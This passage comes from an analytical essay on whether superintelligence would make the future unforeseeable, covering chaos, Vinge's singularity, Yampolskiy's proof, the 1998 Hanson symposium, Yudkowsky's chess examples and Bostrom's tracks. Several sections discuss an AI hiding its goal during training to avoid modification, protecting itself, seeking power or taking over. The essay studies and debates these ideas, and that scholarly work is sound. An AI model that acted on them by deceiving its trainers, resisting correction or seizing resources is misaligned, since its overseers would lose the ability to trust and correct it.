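But correcting a forecast too eagerly can do harm. Local 10's hurricane specialist, Michael Lowry, compares forecasters to a pilot in turbulence, who gradually changes altitude if the bumps continue rather than jerking the plane up or down at each one. The hurricane center likewise shifts its forecasts gradually, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate, because officials use them to order evacuations. As Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecast was more accurate overall but swung back and forth, while the official forecast moved steadily east.

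Another approach is to choose a plan that works across a range of outcomes. The hurricane center's headquarters in Miami has 10-inch concrete walls designed for winds of up to 130 miles an hour. Its builders needed to know that Miami gets hurricanes, but not which ones would come or when.

People can also make their surroundings more regular. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but shaking it fast enough holds it upright. Traffic engineers design roads to prevent the stop-and-go waves that make journey times hard to predict. In the horizon formula, a more regular environment lowers λ, sturdy walls raise the tolerated error, and feedback keeps resetting the initial error.

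### Where control fails

According to AI Impacts, controlling a chaotic system requires acting faster than the errors grow and with the right kind of input. A city may need days to evacuate, so a forecast that becomes accurate only 12 hours before a hurricane arrives is too late for many residents. Controlling a brain completely would take more than one correction a second, some at microscopic points inside it.

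AI Impacts suggests that chaos in the brain might make people harder for a superintelligence to manipulate. This applies to schemes that rely on simulating someone's exact response to a sentence, but manipulation can also work through feedback. A con artist watches how his victim reacts and changes his story, without simulating anyone's neurons.

Being able to predict a system is different from having enough leverage to control it. A weather service may know exactly where a hurricane is going and still have no means of moving it. A tiny push in the right place can have an enormous effect on a chaotic system, so one commenter on Heninger's essay argues that chaos makes systems easier to steer. But the controller would have to predict which push to make, and would have to keep making corrections because countless other tiny disturbances can have equally large effects. AI Impacts notes that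 anyone trying to control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would have to adjust their efforts every day.

Feedback also depends on being able to correct mistakes. A pilot who climbs too far can descend again, but a government that launches nuclear missiles because of a false alarm can't call them back when it discovers the mistake.

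## Why would superintelligence make the future unforeseeable?

Chaos would limit how well a superintelligence could predict the future, as it does for humans. The event horizon thesis is only about human foresight, and would hold even for events that a superintelligence could predict.

### Vinge's opaque wall

Vernor Vinge presented the idea at a NASA symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. At that point, he wrote, "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He called the event a singularity, a word that mathematicians and physicists use for a place where a simple, smooth model breaks down. (In 1998 Vinge explained that he had not meant that anything would become infinite.)

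He thought science fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job is to work out in detail what technology might do. They could once place superhuman minds millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations soon ran into what he called "an opaque wall across the future", and even a story about an interplanetary empire seemed to need characters no human could write.

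Vinge's main evidence was an analogy to the gap between animals and humans. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans can simulate a plan in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds running such simulations much faster still would be as far from us as we are from animals. He also expected the most important new minds to differ from ours in kind, not just in speed, because a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would probably never arrive at a human insight.

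The essay doesn't set out its argument formally, but it amounts to this:

1. Technology will create minds far smarter than any human.
2. Those minds will then determine most of what happens.
3. Humans can't foresee what far smarter minds will do.
4. Therefore humans can't foresee what will happen.

Most of the dispute is about step 3, for which people give three independent reasons. The first is that anyone who could predict every move of a smarter mind would have to be just as smart. The second is that smarter minds may use concepts that we can't grasp. The third is that such minds will make discoveries, which nobody can know in advance.

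### Predicting every move

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky summarized Vinge's school of thought in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Its core claim, he wrote, is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far weirder than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because predicting the chess computer Deep Blue's moves requires playing chess at its level. Yudkowsky himself favored a different school.

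In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) turns the chess argument into a proof. He defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if we know its ultimate goals. He then argues by contradiction that if a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

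The proof is sound if "smart" means able to make good decisions and the predictions have to be right every time. It rules out only a perfect record, and Yampolskiy himself says that statistical predictions can still be better than random ones.

A chess example shows how much better they could be. Suppose a position allows 30 legal moves. A club player thinks a much stronger program will choose one of three, so she gives each of those a 30% chance and divides the remaining 10% among the other 27. If she is well calibrated, she can expect a Brier score of about 0.36 (halved, as before). Someone who gives every move the same chance will score 0.48. She could never beat the program, and any single move she picks will be wrong most of the time, but her forecasts contain a good deal of information.

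The proof also doesn't depend on the program being superhuman. An amateur can't predict every move of a grandmaster, and few voters could predict every decision of a skilled prime minister. People have always lived among others who were better than them at something, and forecasters in the IARPA tournament were still more accurate than even odds would have been on questions about what presidents and generals would do.

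A person might also predict a smarter mind without matching its skill, by running a copy of it. Someone who barely knew the rules of chess could predict each of Deep Blue's moves by running its program on a fast enough computer. Yampolskiy could reply that the person and the copy together play as well as Deep Blue. The proof would then hold, but only for people without such tools, so it would not rule out using a trustworthy AI to predict another AI.

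Yampolskiy suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an agent's actions will surprise us in proportion to the gap between its intelligence and ours. That can't be true of every activity, since its moves in tic-tac-toe wouldn't surprise us however large the gap.

Yampolskiy also appeals to older theorems about computers. *Rice's theorem* implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever produce a particular output. Engineers can still prove that a particular program behaves as it should, especially if they wrote it with such a proof in mind. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that some processes are *computationally irreducible*, meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some of these processes become predictable when one ignores the small details, as a long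 run of coin tosses does.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody will ever make AI completely safe, but that people can make it safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design. His theorem therefore supports the claim that people can't predict the details of what a superintelligence does. It doesn't show that human forecasts of the effects would fail to beat a baseline.

### Discoveries that nobody has made

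The philosopher Karl Popper made a more general argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), long before Vinge's essay. He opposed thinkers, including Marxists, who believed they had found laws that govern history. Popper argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how knowledge will grow. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

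Popper's reason for the second step is that predicting a discovery in full amounts to making it. A physicist who predicted the full content of general relativity in 1900 would have discovered it 15 years before Einstein. Popper argued that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, could foresee its own future results in this way. If he was right, a superintelligence could not foresee its own discoveries either.

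Popper's argument rules out forecasts of events only to the extent that they depend on new knowledge. He allowed that economists, for instance, might predict that certain developments will take place under certain conditions.

The physicist David Deutsch developed the idea in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He uses "prediction" for conclusions that follow from good explanations we already have, and "prophecy" for claims about things that depend on knowledge nobody has created yet. A Russian roulette player knows the possible outcomes and their odds, but Deutsch thinks we don't yet know the possible outcomes for civilization. People in 1900, for example, had never thought of the internet, so they had no view on how likely it was.

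This is the best argument that we can't foresee the range of possible futures. But it applies to any society that makes discoveries, so it doesn't show that superintelligence would create a new barrier. Deutsch himself doubts it would. He thinks humans can in principle understand anything that can be understood, and that machines could surpass us only in speed and memory, which we could also improve with technology.

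Superintelligence might speed up discovery. If discoveries came ten times as fast, a general would know as little about weapons ten years ahead as a general in 1850 knew about the weapons of 1950. Vinge expected such a speed-up, and wrote that developments once thought a million years away would probably happen in the next century.

The main reply to Popper and Deutsch is that we can know general facts about discoverers without knowing what they will discover. We may know what a laboratory is looking for, how much money it has and how quickly its earlier projects went. Forecasters have used such facts with some success. The median survey forecast of AI's 2025 score on FrontierMath was almost exactly right, although few respondents can have known which new training methods would produce it. Kahn and Wiener's 1967 forecasts about computing did well, although the two could not have designed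 the chips.

This reply works less well for discoveries that nobody was looking for. Wilhelm Röntgen was studying electrical discharges in glass tubes when he came across X-rays in 1895. Even with a perfect description of his aims and budget, no one could have predicted that hospitals would soon be photographing bones. A superintelligence would probably make both intended and unexpected discoveries, and we have no good way to estimate how much of its effect on the world would come from the unexpected ones.

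### The 1998 symposium

The economist Robin Hanson thought people talked about the singularity a lot without examining it critically. For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. An open discussion followed on a mailing list for technology enthusiasts, and Hanson kept 15 of the posts (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

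Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines would ever match humans. But he noted that this group most often criticized his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims that people often treat as one: that progress will become extremely fast, that superintelligence will arrive, and that nobody can predict what follows. He called unpredictability "a very strong claim", because it means that we have no knowledge of that world and can't get any. He argued that if this were true, we would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, since we couldn't predict how anything we do now would affect the result.

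That unwelcome consequence doesn't make the claim false. Someone who accepted the claim might still have a reason to delay superintelligence, because she could foresee some of what would happen before it arrived. But Bostrom's point is a problem for Vinge, whose essay urged people to think about how to bring about the change safely. Vinge compared the change to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and admitted that the right push might not be obvious. If he had believed that we could know nothing at all, he would have had no reason to prefer one push to another.

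Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He thought that if several superintelligences competed, economics would explain some of their behavior, and that we might learn much more from knowing their values. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so they show only that someone can make reasoned predictions about superintelligence.

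He added that a world might be impossible to imagine and still be partly predictable. We may not know what a far more intense kind of pleasure would feel like, but we could still predict that beings who value it will try to produce it. Similarly, a person blind from birth can't picture red, but she knows that most drivers will stop at a red light.

### Goldfish and general minds

Vinge said that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson objected that this comparison puts all minds on a single scale, on which each creature is baffled by anything much further up. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, one difficulty with such scales is that they place narrow AI systems below humans because each can do so few things, even though those systems beat us at some tasks.

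According to Hanson, the main reason goldfish can't understand us is that they seem incapable of any abstract thought. Humans have general language, which lets them express and share almost any idea, and they have sciences of how minds work. A group can often understand things that are too complex for one person to hold in her head. He therefore saw the future as a "fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than a wall blocking our view of it.

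In *Incomprehensible Minds*, Hanson (1998) argued that we can use concepts we already have to imagine many kinds of minds and consider which ones people would want to build. The view that superintelligence will be incomprehensible implies that the world will start to produce minds we can't imagine this way before it has built many of the kinds we can, and that the ones we can't imagine will be the ones that matter. Hanson found this hard to believe.

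Damien Sullivan, another contributor, argued from the theory of computation. Any general-purpose computer can run any program that another can, if it has enough time and memory, and a person with pencil and paper can follow the same steps. He compared the difference between us and a superintelligence to the difference between an old computer and a new one, rather than between a wristwatch and a computer.

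Being able to follow a machine's steps eventually is little help to a forecaster. If a machine performed 10¹⁵ steps a second, a person doing one step a second without sleeping would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of its work. She might also carry out every step correctly without ever seeing what the steps were for. Sullivan's argument is a reason to doubt that some ideas are permanently beyond our understanding, but it doesn't establish that we could grasp them before they affected us.

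Hanson also used an analogy from one of Vinge's defenders, who had compared humans trying to understand posthumans to children trying to understand adults. In *Human Speculation on Posthuman Minds & Motives* (1998), he pointed out that nearly all children succeed. But they succeed because their brains develop into adult brains and adults spend years teaching them. The comparison suggests that we could understand posthumans if we became posthuman, which Vinge would not have denied.

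Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. He still intuitively favored the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible. Much of human thought is unconscious, and the same might be true of a superhuman mind. Its conscious part might be no deeper than a person's, but it might draw on an extraordinarily good intuition that coordinated huge amounts of information. We could imagine such a mind fairly easily, even if we couldn't follow how it reached its conclusions.

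### Limits that would bind any mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and argued that an event is predictable to the extent that we can give unequal probabilities to its possible outcomes. For example, nobody was certain who would win the 1996 US presidential election, but the evidence made Bill Clinton much more likely to win than Bob Dole. By that standard, Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that we can make no useful predictions about a world dominated by AI.

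Nielsen proposed starting with what we can exclude. Einstein's special theory of relativity implies that a signal faster than light could be used to send messages into the past, which is a good reason to think that nothing will ever send such a signal. In 1982 physicists proved that the laws of quantum mechanics forbid a machine that copies unknown quantum states. The proof used only facts known since the 1920s. Nielsen concluded that we could learn much more about the limits on future technology without being able to predict the technology itself.

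These limits are especially useful against Deutsch's argument because they apply to every possible outcome, including those nobody has thought of. We can't list everything a superintelligence might build, but we can still say that none of it will send messages faster than light. Yampolskiy cites a similar example from chemistry. We know its rules well enough to doubt that even the smartest agent could turn lead into gold with ordinary, non-radioactive chemicals.

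The objection to this is that earlier generations were also confident. Yampolskiy quotes the argument that people of the 10th century could not have foreseen what people of the 20th could do, though both had the same kind of brain, and asks why we should be the first to know the true laws of the universe. Our physics has far better evidence than any 10th-century theory had. The larger weakness of Nielsen's approach is that we can infer almost nothing from physical limits about whether people will have jobs or who will govern them, and Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could forecast institutions in such a world.

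### What ants know about people

In the mailing-list discussion of the comparison with insects, the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects probably don't understand anything, so we should ask whether they can predict us in the terms that matter to them. A butterfly's instincts contain a rough model of the world in which a large animal is something to avoid. That model works fairly well on people, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Ants, fleas and cockroaches have done even better, and live well alongside us without any idea of what we are doing.

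Finney concluded that even if we are like ants to a superintelligence, we may be able to predict some simple things about its behavior. He was using Vinge's own comparison to argue against the strong form of Vinge's thesis.

This is not very reassuring, however, because the insects' models come from evolving near large animals for a long time, and nothing comparable has prepared us for superintelligence. The models also fail when people do something new. An ant may be right about people most of the time, but nothing in its instincts could warn it that a road crew will pave over its nest next week, which matters more to the ant than anything it can predict about us.

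### "Qualitatively less understandable"

In his replies, Vinge reduced his position to the claims that creating superhuman intelligence seemed plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would lead to progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He thought this mild form of his position was still very credible. He also said that he liked to speculate about superhuman minds, and that doing so would be "a matter of life and death" if they emerged slowly.

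Vinge himself made tentative predictions about the world after superintelligence. At the end of his 1993 essay, he wrote that strongly superhuman minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, and that parts of a self might be copied or merged. He thought our notions of good and evil would fit such beings badly, because those notions assume separate minds that don't change much.

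One participant, Michael Lorrey, suggested that the singularity is a horizon, which recedes as we approach it. If technology makes us smarter on the way, we will always be able to see a little further ahead. Vinge agreed that it would look this way to someone who became superhuman, but he disliked the word "horizon" because it suggests that the same person arrives at the other side. An embryo develops step by step into a child, yet few people would call the child merely an improved embryo. If he was right, the foresight of enhanced people would be little comfort to those of us who stay as we are.

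Hanson found little to object to in the milder wording, but he disputed the timing. In *Singularity* (1998), he wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that after a billion years of progress, our descendants might live in a world we can't picture. He found it radical of Vinge to suggest that this could happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

Vinge had argued that faster thinking would mean faster progress. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years without any change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become much faster over the past century without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that computers might have contributed too little thinking so far to make a difference. Hanson soon gave up trying to get a more specific claim from Vinge, and complained that Vinge seemed to use "singularity"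 to mean only that superhumans would bring big changes.

### Which premises survive

None of the symposium's arguments refutes the premise that technology will create far smarter minds, and few contributors disputed it. Vinge was less sure than his reputation suggests. In September 1998, he ranked the possibilities and judged the second most likely to be that no singularity would happen, because people would never learn to manage very complex software.

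The premise that those minds would determine most of what happens is weaker. Nielsen noted that very intelligent beings may not want to run other people's lives, citing the physicist Richard Feynman, who never ran for president. A superintelligence might be interested in things that humans hardly compete for, so parts of human life would remain as predictable as they are now. Vinge granted that this was plausible. Max More, another contributor, thought that slow-moving institutions would hold back even a superintelligence that wanted to change the world.

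The premise that humans can't foresee what far smarter minds will do holds for their exact actions, which are what Yampolskiy's proof covers. Any list of outcomes we wrote today would plausibly also leave out some important ones, but that would be true of the next century even without superintelligence. None of the arguments shows that we couldn't estimate the odds of the outcomes we can describe. The argument from concepts we lack would come closest if it were sound, but nobody has given an example of such a concept, and perhaps nobody could.

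The conclusion also depends on the premise that people who can't foresee a mind's actions can't foresee the results either, which Vinge's defenders seldom state. Deep Blue's developers knew it would try to win, even though they didn't know which moves it would make.

None of these objections refutes Vinge's milder claim, partly because it is so vague. He didn't say how much less understandable progress would become or how to measure it, so no outcome would clearly contradict him. A testable version might be that forecasters who now have a skill score of 0.4 on political and economic questions a year ahead will score close to zero on the same kind of questions once superintelligence exists.

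## Can an outcome be predicted when the actions leading to it cannot?

An outcome can sometimes be predicted even when the actions leading to it cannot. A chess player facing a much stronger opponent can't predict her opponent's next move, but she can be almost certain that she will lose.

### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

Eliezer Yudkowsky developed this point in October 2008, in essays that include *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*. He admits that he has no idea what move the former world champion Garry Kasparov would play in a given position. He could only guess the best move he can find himself, and he would guess the same for an ordinary grandmaster, whom he calls Mr. G. His belief that Kasparov is the better player is a prediction that a game between the two will end in one of the many positions that count as a win for Kasparov. A draw or a win for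 Mr. G would be evidence against that belief.

His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't tell which way the friend will turn at each intersection, but he is confident that they will arrive. He doesn't need to know where the trip begins, whereas an astronomer predicts where a planet will be by working forward from where it is now. His prediction depends on knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

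One reader objected that a pinball's path is also hard to predict, yet the ball will end up in the hole at the bottom, even though gravity isn't intelligent. Others replied that the ball can get stuck, and that gravity never sends water a little way uphill so that it can flow a long way down later. A driver does something similar when he heads away from the airport to reach a faster road. Another reply was that anyone who knows the chance of each bounce can calculate where the ball will go, whereas with Kasparov you also have to know that he is trying to win.

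### A player that picks moves at random

In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine imitates Kasparov by picking chess moves at random. On each turn, you assign a probability to every move Kasparov might make, and the machine uses those probabilities to pick its move. If you give a knight move 30%, the machine has a 30% chance of playing it.

Suppose you assign well-calibrated probabilities to Kasparov's possible chess moves, and a machine picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article from an online encyclopedia about AI safety, points out that giving 5% to each of 20 legal moves guarantees calibration. You would then assign the same probabilities to the machine's next move as to Kasparov's, but the machine would lose to him.

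In some positions, four moves look equally good to you, but three of them lose for reasons you can't see. You give each move a 25% chance of being played. Kasparov plays the good one, while the machine plays it only a quarter of the time. Over many such positions, your forecasts are calibrated for both players. But only Kasparov's choice depends on a fact about the position that you don't know.

The machine will also sometimes make moves that look terrible. Suppose you give such moves a 5% probability on each turn, in case Kasparov sees something you have missed. Over 40 turns, the chance that the machine plays at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. A move like that from a strong player like Kasparov is probably brilliant and should make you more pessimistic about winning, whereas from the machine it is probably as bad as it looks and should make you more optimistic.

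A weak player can't always tell which moves Kasparov would never make, so a calibrated forecaster may still give those moves some chance, though some readers thought it would give them none. Another reader predicted that the machine would play extremely well if Kasparov supplied the probabilities for his own moves. If so, the original machine plays badly more because the person who supplied its probabilities knew too little than because it chooses moves by chance.

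The example seems paradoxical because the moves of a game determine who wins. If you could work out every consequence of the rules of chess, you would have to give two players the same chance of winning whenever you gave them the same probabilities for every move. Nobody can work out all those consequences, so your belief that Kasparov will win contains information that your forecasts of his moves leave out.

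### Eighty bits about the moves

Each *bit* of uncertainty, the unit from the phone study, doubles the number of equally likely possibilities. If four moves by the stronger player seem equally plausible at each of 40 turns, each turn adds 2 bits, and the whole game has 80 bits. That makes 2⁸⁰, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴, equally likely sequences, without counting any uncertainty about the opponent's replies.

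Now suppose that you are 99% sure that the stronger player will win. The uncertainty left about whether she does is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.014 + 0.066 = 0.08 bits,

about a thousandth of the uncertainty about her moves.

A large gap like this is unsurprising when nearly all the possible sequences lead to the same result, such as a fairly even split in a hundred coin tosses. But in chess, it can be that only one of the four plausible moves is sound at every turn. A player who chooses among them at random then has one chance in 2⁸⁰ of finding all 40 sound moves. Her moves are as uncertain as the strong player's, at 80 bits, but she will almost certainly lose. We therefore can't predict the winner from the 80 bits. The 99% comes from knowing that the strong player wants to win and is good at chess.

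Better tools can reduce uncertainty about a chess player's moves. In *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017), the computer scientist Kenneth Regan describes a model that uses strong chess programs' ratings of the available moves to estimate how likely a player of a given skill is to choose each one. But no one has a stronger program that could rate a superintelligence's options.

### Hard calls and easy calls

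Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The first part of their online supplement, *Resources for Introduction*, has the heading "Hard Calls and Easy Calls". An easy call is a prediction one can make with confidence, often about where events will end up, while a hard call might be about when or how they will get there.

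*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* uses the program Stockfish 17 in its version of the chess example. It argues that the smarter an AI is, the harder it is to predict exactly what it will do, but the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. Yampolskiy's proof that nobody can predict every decision of a smarter mind is compatible with this, because the proof covers only the decisions, not their outcome.

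*When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* argues that the arrival date of dangerous AI is hard to predict, and compares it with the physicist Leo Szilard's warning to the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939. Szilard was right that such weapons were possible, but he could not have known that the first would be ready to test in six years. On Metaculus, the community's estimate for the arrival of general AI was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023, which is the kind of movement we would expect if the date were hard to predict.

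The distinction is sensible, but we still need a way to know which calls are easy. We remember Szilard's warning because it came true. In the 1950s, enthusiasts for nuclear power promised energy too cheap to meter, which may have looked like an easy call to them too. Volunteers in the IARPA tournament were right only 84% of the time when they said they were certain. Yudkowsky himself was cautious about this. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* (2008), he wrote that he tried to ask which possibilities were allowed and which were ruled out, and that only a few claims about the future should seem forced.

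The result of a chess game is easy to predict when we know what the stronger player wants, her advantage is large, nobody equally strong is working against her, and the rules define a win in advance. Outside chess, any of these conditions can fail.

### How large must the advantage be?

Being the better player isn't enough for a 99% forecast. Chess organizations use the Elo system, in which a player rated *d* points above her opponent can expect to score

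1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of the available points, with a draw counting as half. At his best, Kasparov was about 300 points above an ordinary grandmaster, so he could expect about 85%. A score of 99% takes a lead of about 800 points. Such gaps do exist. The writer of *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, an amateur, expects that he would lose all of 10,000 games against the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, barring something like a stroke.

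No rating system measures how large a lead a superintelligence would have in, say, taking over a country. How much intelligence helps depends on the activity, as the comparison of tic-tac-toe, chess and pinball showed. Chess also gives both sides the same pieces, and even a grandmaster may lose to a club player if she starts without her queen. A superintelligence might start with no money or factories, on computers that its opponents can turn off. Or it might start with an advantage that no chess player has, such as a million copies of itself. Chess shows that a large enough advantage makes the result predictable, but not how large a superintelligence's advantage would be.

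### Bostrom's tracks

The friend's drive is predictable partly because we know where he wants to go. In his 1998 reply to Vinge, Bostrom argued that we might also know what a superintelligence wants. He reasoned that the people who create it should be able to influence its values, and that its technology would then let it make the world fit those values. To predict the long-run future, we would have to work out what its creators will want.

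Bostrom expected only a fairly small number of values to be plausible for a superintelligence. For each one, there is a state of the world that contains as much of the valued thing as possible. His *track hypothesis* is that the future has several possible courses, or tracks, and that once events are on one of them, they will move toward its end state and stop there. For instance, a superintelligence that values pleasure will gradually rearrange all the matter it can reach into whatever holds the most pleasure. If there were five plausible values, all equally likely, a forecaster would have only 2.3 bits of uncertainty about the end state, even if she knew nothing about the actions leading to it.

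This works only if the superintelligence ends up with the values its creators intended. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give it others. He thought the only implausible thing about a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to make as many park benches as possible was that anyone would want to build one. Someone might still build one by accident. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes the common worry that developers can't be very confident, before they release an AI, that it has the goals they intended. Tarsney is unsure how hard this problem will turn out to be.

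The hypothesis also assumes that values are quantities to maximize, but many aren't. Suppose the creators want people to keep running their own lives, and the superintelligence respects this. We would then know its values perfectly, but the future would still depend on what billions of people chose to do, which is as hard to forecast as ever.

### Winning without knowing what a win looks like

Even if the track hypothesis is true and we know which value will prevail, we may not be able to describe the result, as Bostrom conceded. In his view, a superintelligence whose goal is to maximize pleasure will succeed, but nobody knows what a universe with the most possible pleasure would look like. We might not recognize the end state of a track even from a picture, unlike checkmate, which a child can learn to recognize.

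A forecast of success also leaves out side effects. According to AISafety.info's *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, if we can't predict a superintelligence's actions, we can't predict the harm they might do along the way. We may be sure that the friend will get us to the airport without knowing whether he will run red lights. Side effects don't matter much in chess, because a player who has lost seldom cares which of her pieces survived. But people would have to live with all the effects of a superintelligence's actions. If it set out to eliminate malaria, we might be able to predict reliably that it would succeed and still have no idea who would govern Africa afterward.

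Most questions that forecasters now answer are about side effects in this sense. Few superintelligences would have goals about the unemployment rate or the border between two countries, so being confident that they will reach their goals does little to help us answer such questions.

### When nobody knows the goal

The argument is weakest when we don't know what the superintelligence wants. Its past behavior may not reveal its goal, even if everything it has done leads to one kind of result, because the same behavior usually fits several goals. If a friend has driven you to the airport 20 times, he may want you to catch your flights, or he may like the airport café. You can't tell which until the two motives would lead him to act differently, such as when the café closes. An AI could also hide its goal. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the worry that a system might pursue its trainers'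 objective during training only to avoid being modified.

A more ambitious reply is that we can predict some of an AI's behavior without knowing its goal. *Instrumental convergence* is the idea that certain subgoals are useful for a wide range of final goals. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom are its best-known proponents. An AI can't fetch coffee or make paperclips if it's destroyed, so either goal gives it a reason to protect itself. Other proposed subgoals are keeping its final goal unchanged, gaining resources and information, becoming smarter and keeping options open. Even an AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of π could benefit from more computers, and therefore from more energy and materials.

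Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine. If we saw superconducting cables in it, we could guess that the aliens wanted to move electricity efficiently, even if we had no idea what the electricity was for.

We can make a forecast about an AI's choice even if we don't know its goals. Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The first lets it bring about outcome A, B or C, and the second leads only to D. If we know nothing about its goals, each outcome is equally likely to be its favorite, so it has a 75% chance of choosing the first door. If there were 99 outcomes behind the first door and one behind the second, the chance would be 99%. Tarsney applies the same kind of assumption more generally. He represents our ignorance by an AI with randomly generated preferences, and asks which options most such AIs would choose.

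He concludes that there is some truth in the idea that AIs would tend to seek power, meaning roughly the ability to achieve one's goals. But he also proves that no shared subgoal, including power, can be used to rank all the options an AI might face. For example, one option might bring more computers and another more political allies. Which gives the AI more power depends on its goals, which we don't know. In such cases, instrumental convergence doesn't help us predict its choice.

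The calculation with the doors also assumes that all goals are equally likely. But developers train AIs to be useful and to obey certain rules, so the AIs' actual goals might make them more or less inclined to seek power than random goals would.

Other philosophers are more skeptical than Tarsney. He reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts that some subgoals are shared but doesn't think power is one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defenses of instrumental convergence, both informal arguments and mathematical theorems, don't establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. Tarsney agrees that the theorems have a narrow scope. Most assume that the AI maximizes a sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. One divides the world into separate regions and sets rules for how resources grow in each.

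An AI might not seize power even if power would be useful to it. Money is useful for almost any human goal, and most people try to earn some, but few rob banks. Robbery is risky, many people think it is wrong, and most goals don't require that much money. An AI with a modest goal, or one that its developers had trained to respect limits, might likewise seek only a modest amount of power.

Tarsney thinks the prediction is more reliable for an AI with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Control over almost everything would serve almost any goal, so the problem of comparing computers with allies would largely disappear. The bank robber's risk would also be smaller. But this helps only a forecaster who already knows that the AI has such a chance, which depends on how large its advantage is.

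Even if the prediction is right, we would know only that the AI will gather resources, not what it will do with them. That might be enough for Yudkowsky and Soares, since humans also need land and energy and could die if an AI took them.

### Several superintelligences

When two copies of Stockfish play each other, we can't predict the winner just from knowing that each is trying to win and is far better than any human. We would have the same difficulty predicting the future of the world if there were several equally strong superintelligences with different goals.

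*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a collection of posts mostly from 2008, discusses whether one competitor would get far ahead of the rest. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the others, such as early wins that make later wins easier, and conditions that narrow it, such as leaks of information and shared technical standards. He thought leaks were the main reason farming and industry had produced less lopsided winners than some earlier innovations, and he expected this to continue.

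Hanson's test case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, whose team used computers to build better tools for building tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. It had a huge head start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's list and added how quickly a competitor's output improves the competitor itself. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. An AI that could redesign itself might be more like human brains in this respect. Engelbart's failure doesn't settle the question, because his tools never did much of the inventing.

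Bostrom suspected there might be only one superintelligence, or several that didn't compete. If several did compete, he expected economic rationality to make some aspects of their behavior predictable. *Institutional AI* similarly lists rational economic behavior among the subgoals that advanced systems would share. Suppose two superintelligences want the same piece of land. One would give up as much as 10 units of energy for it and the other as much as 6. If they can trade freely, economic theory implies that the first will end up with the land, whoever owned it at the start. If it has to buy from the second, the price will be between 6 and 10 units of energy. We can predict this without knowing why either wants the land.

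But we couldn't predict what the buyer would build there, or the exact price, which depends on how well each one bargains. The forecast assumes that both respect property rights. A superintelligence that could take the land for less than 6 units of energy would have no economic reason to pay for it. Economists can often predict what people will do under a given set of rules, but these competitors might be able to set their own rules.

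## Does an unpredictable world make superintelligence's effects less foreseeable?

Forecasters can't tell which families will lose their homes, when the next recession will start or what people will do with a new invention. This unpredictability alone doesn't establish any of the three conclusions that people draw from it about superintelligence: that it can't make the future much less predictable, that its effects would be modest, or that we have no good reason to fear it. Each conclusion needs a further premise, and some of those premises are much weaker than others.

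### Can people lose foresight they never had?

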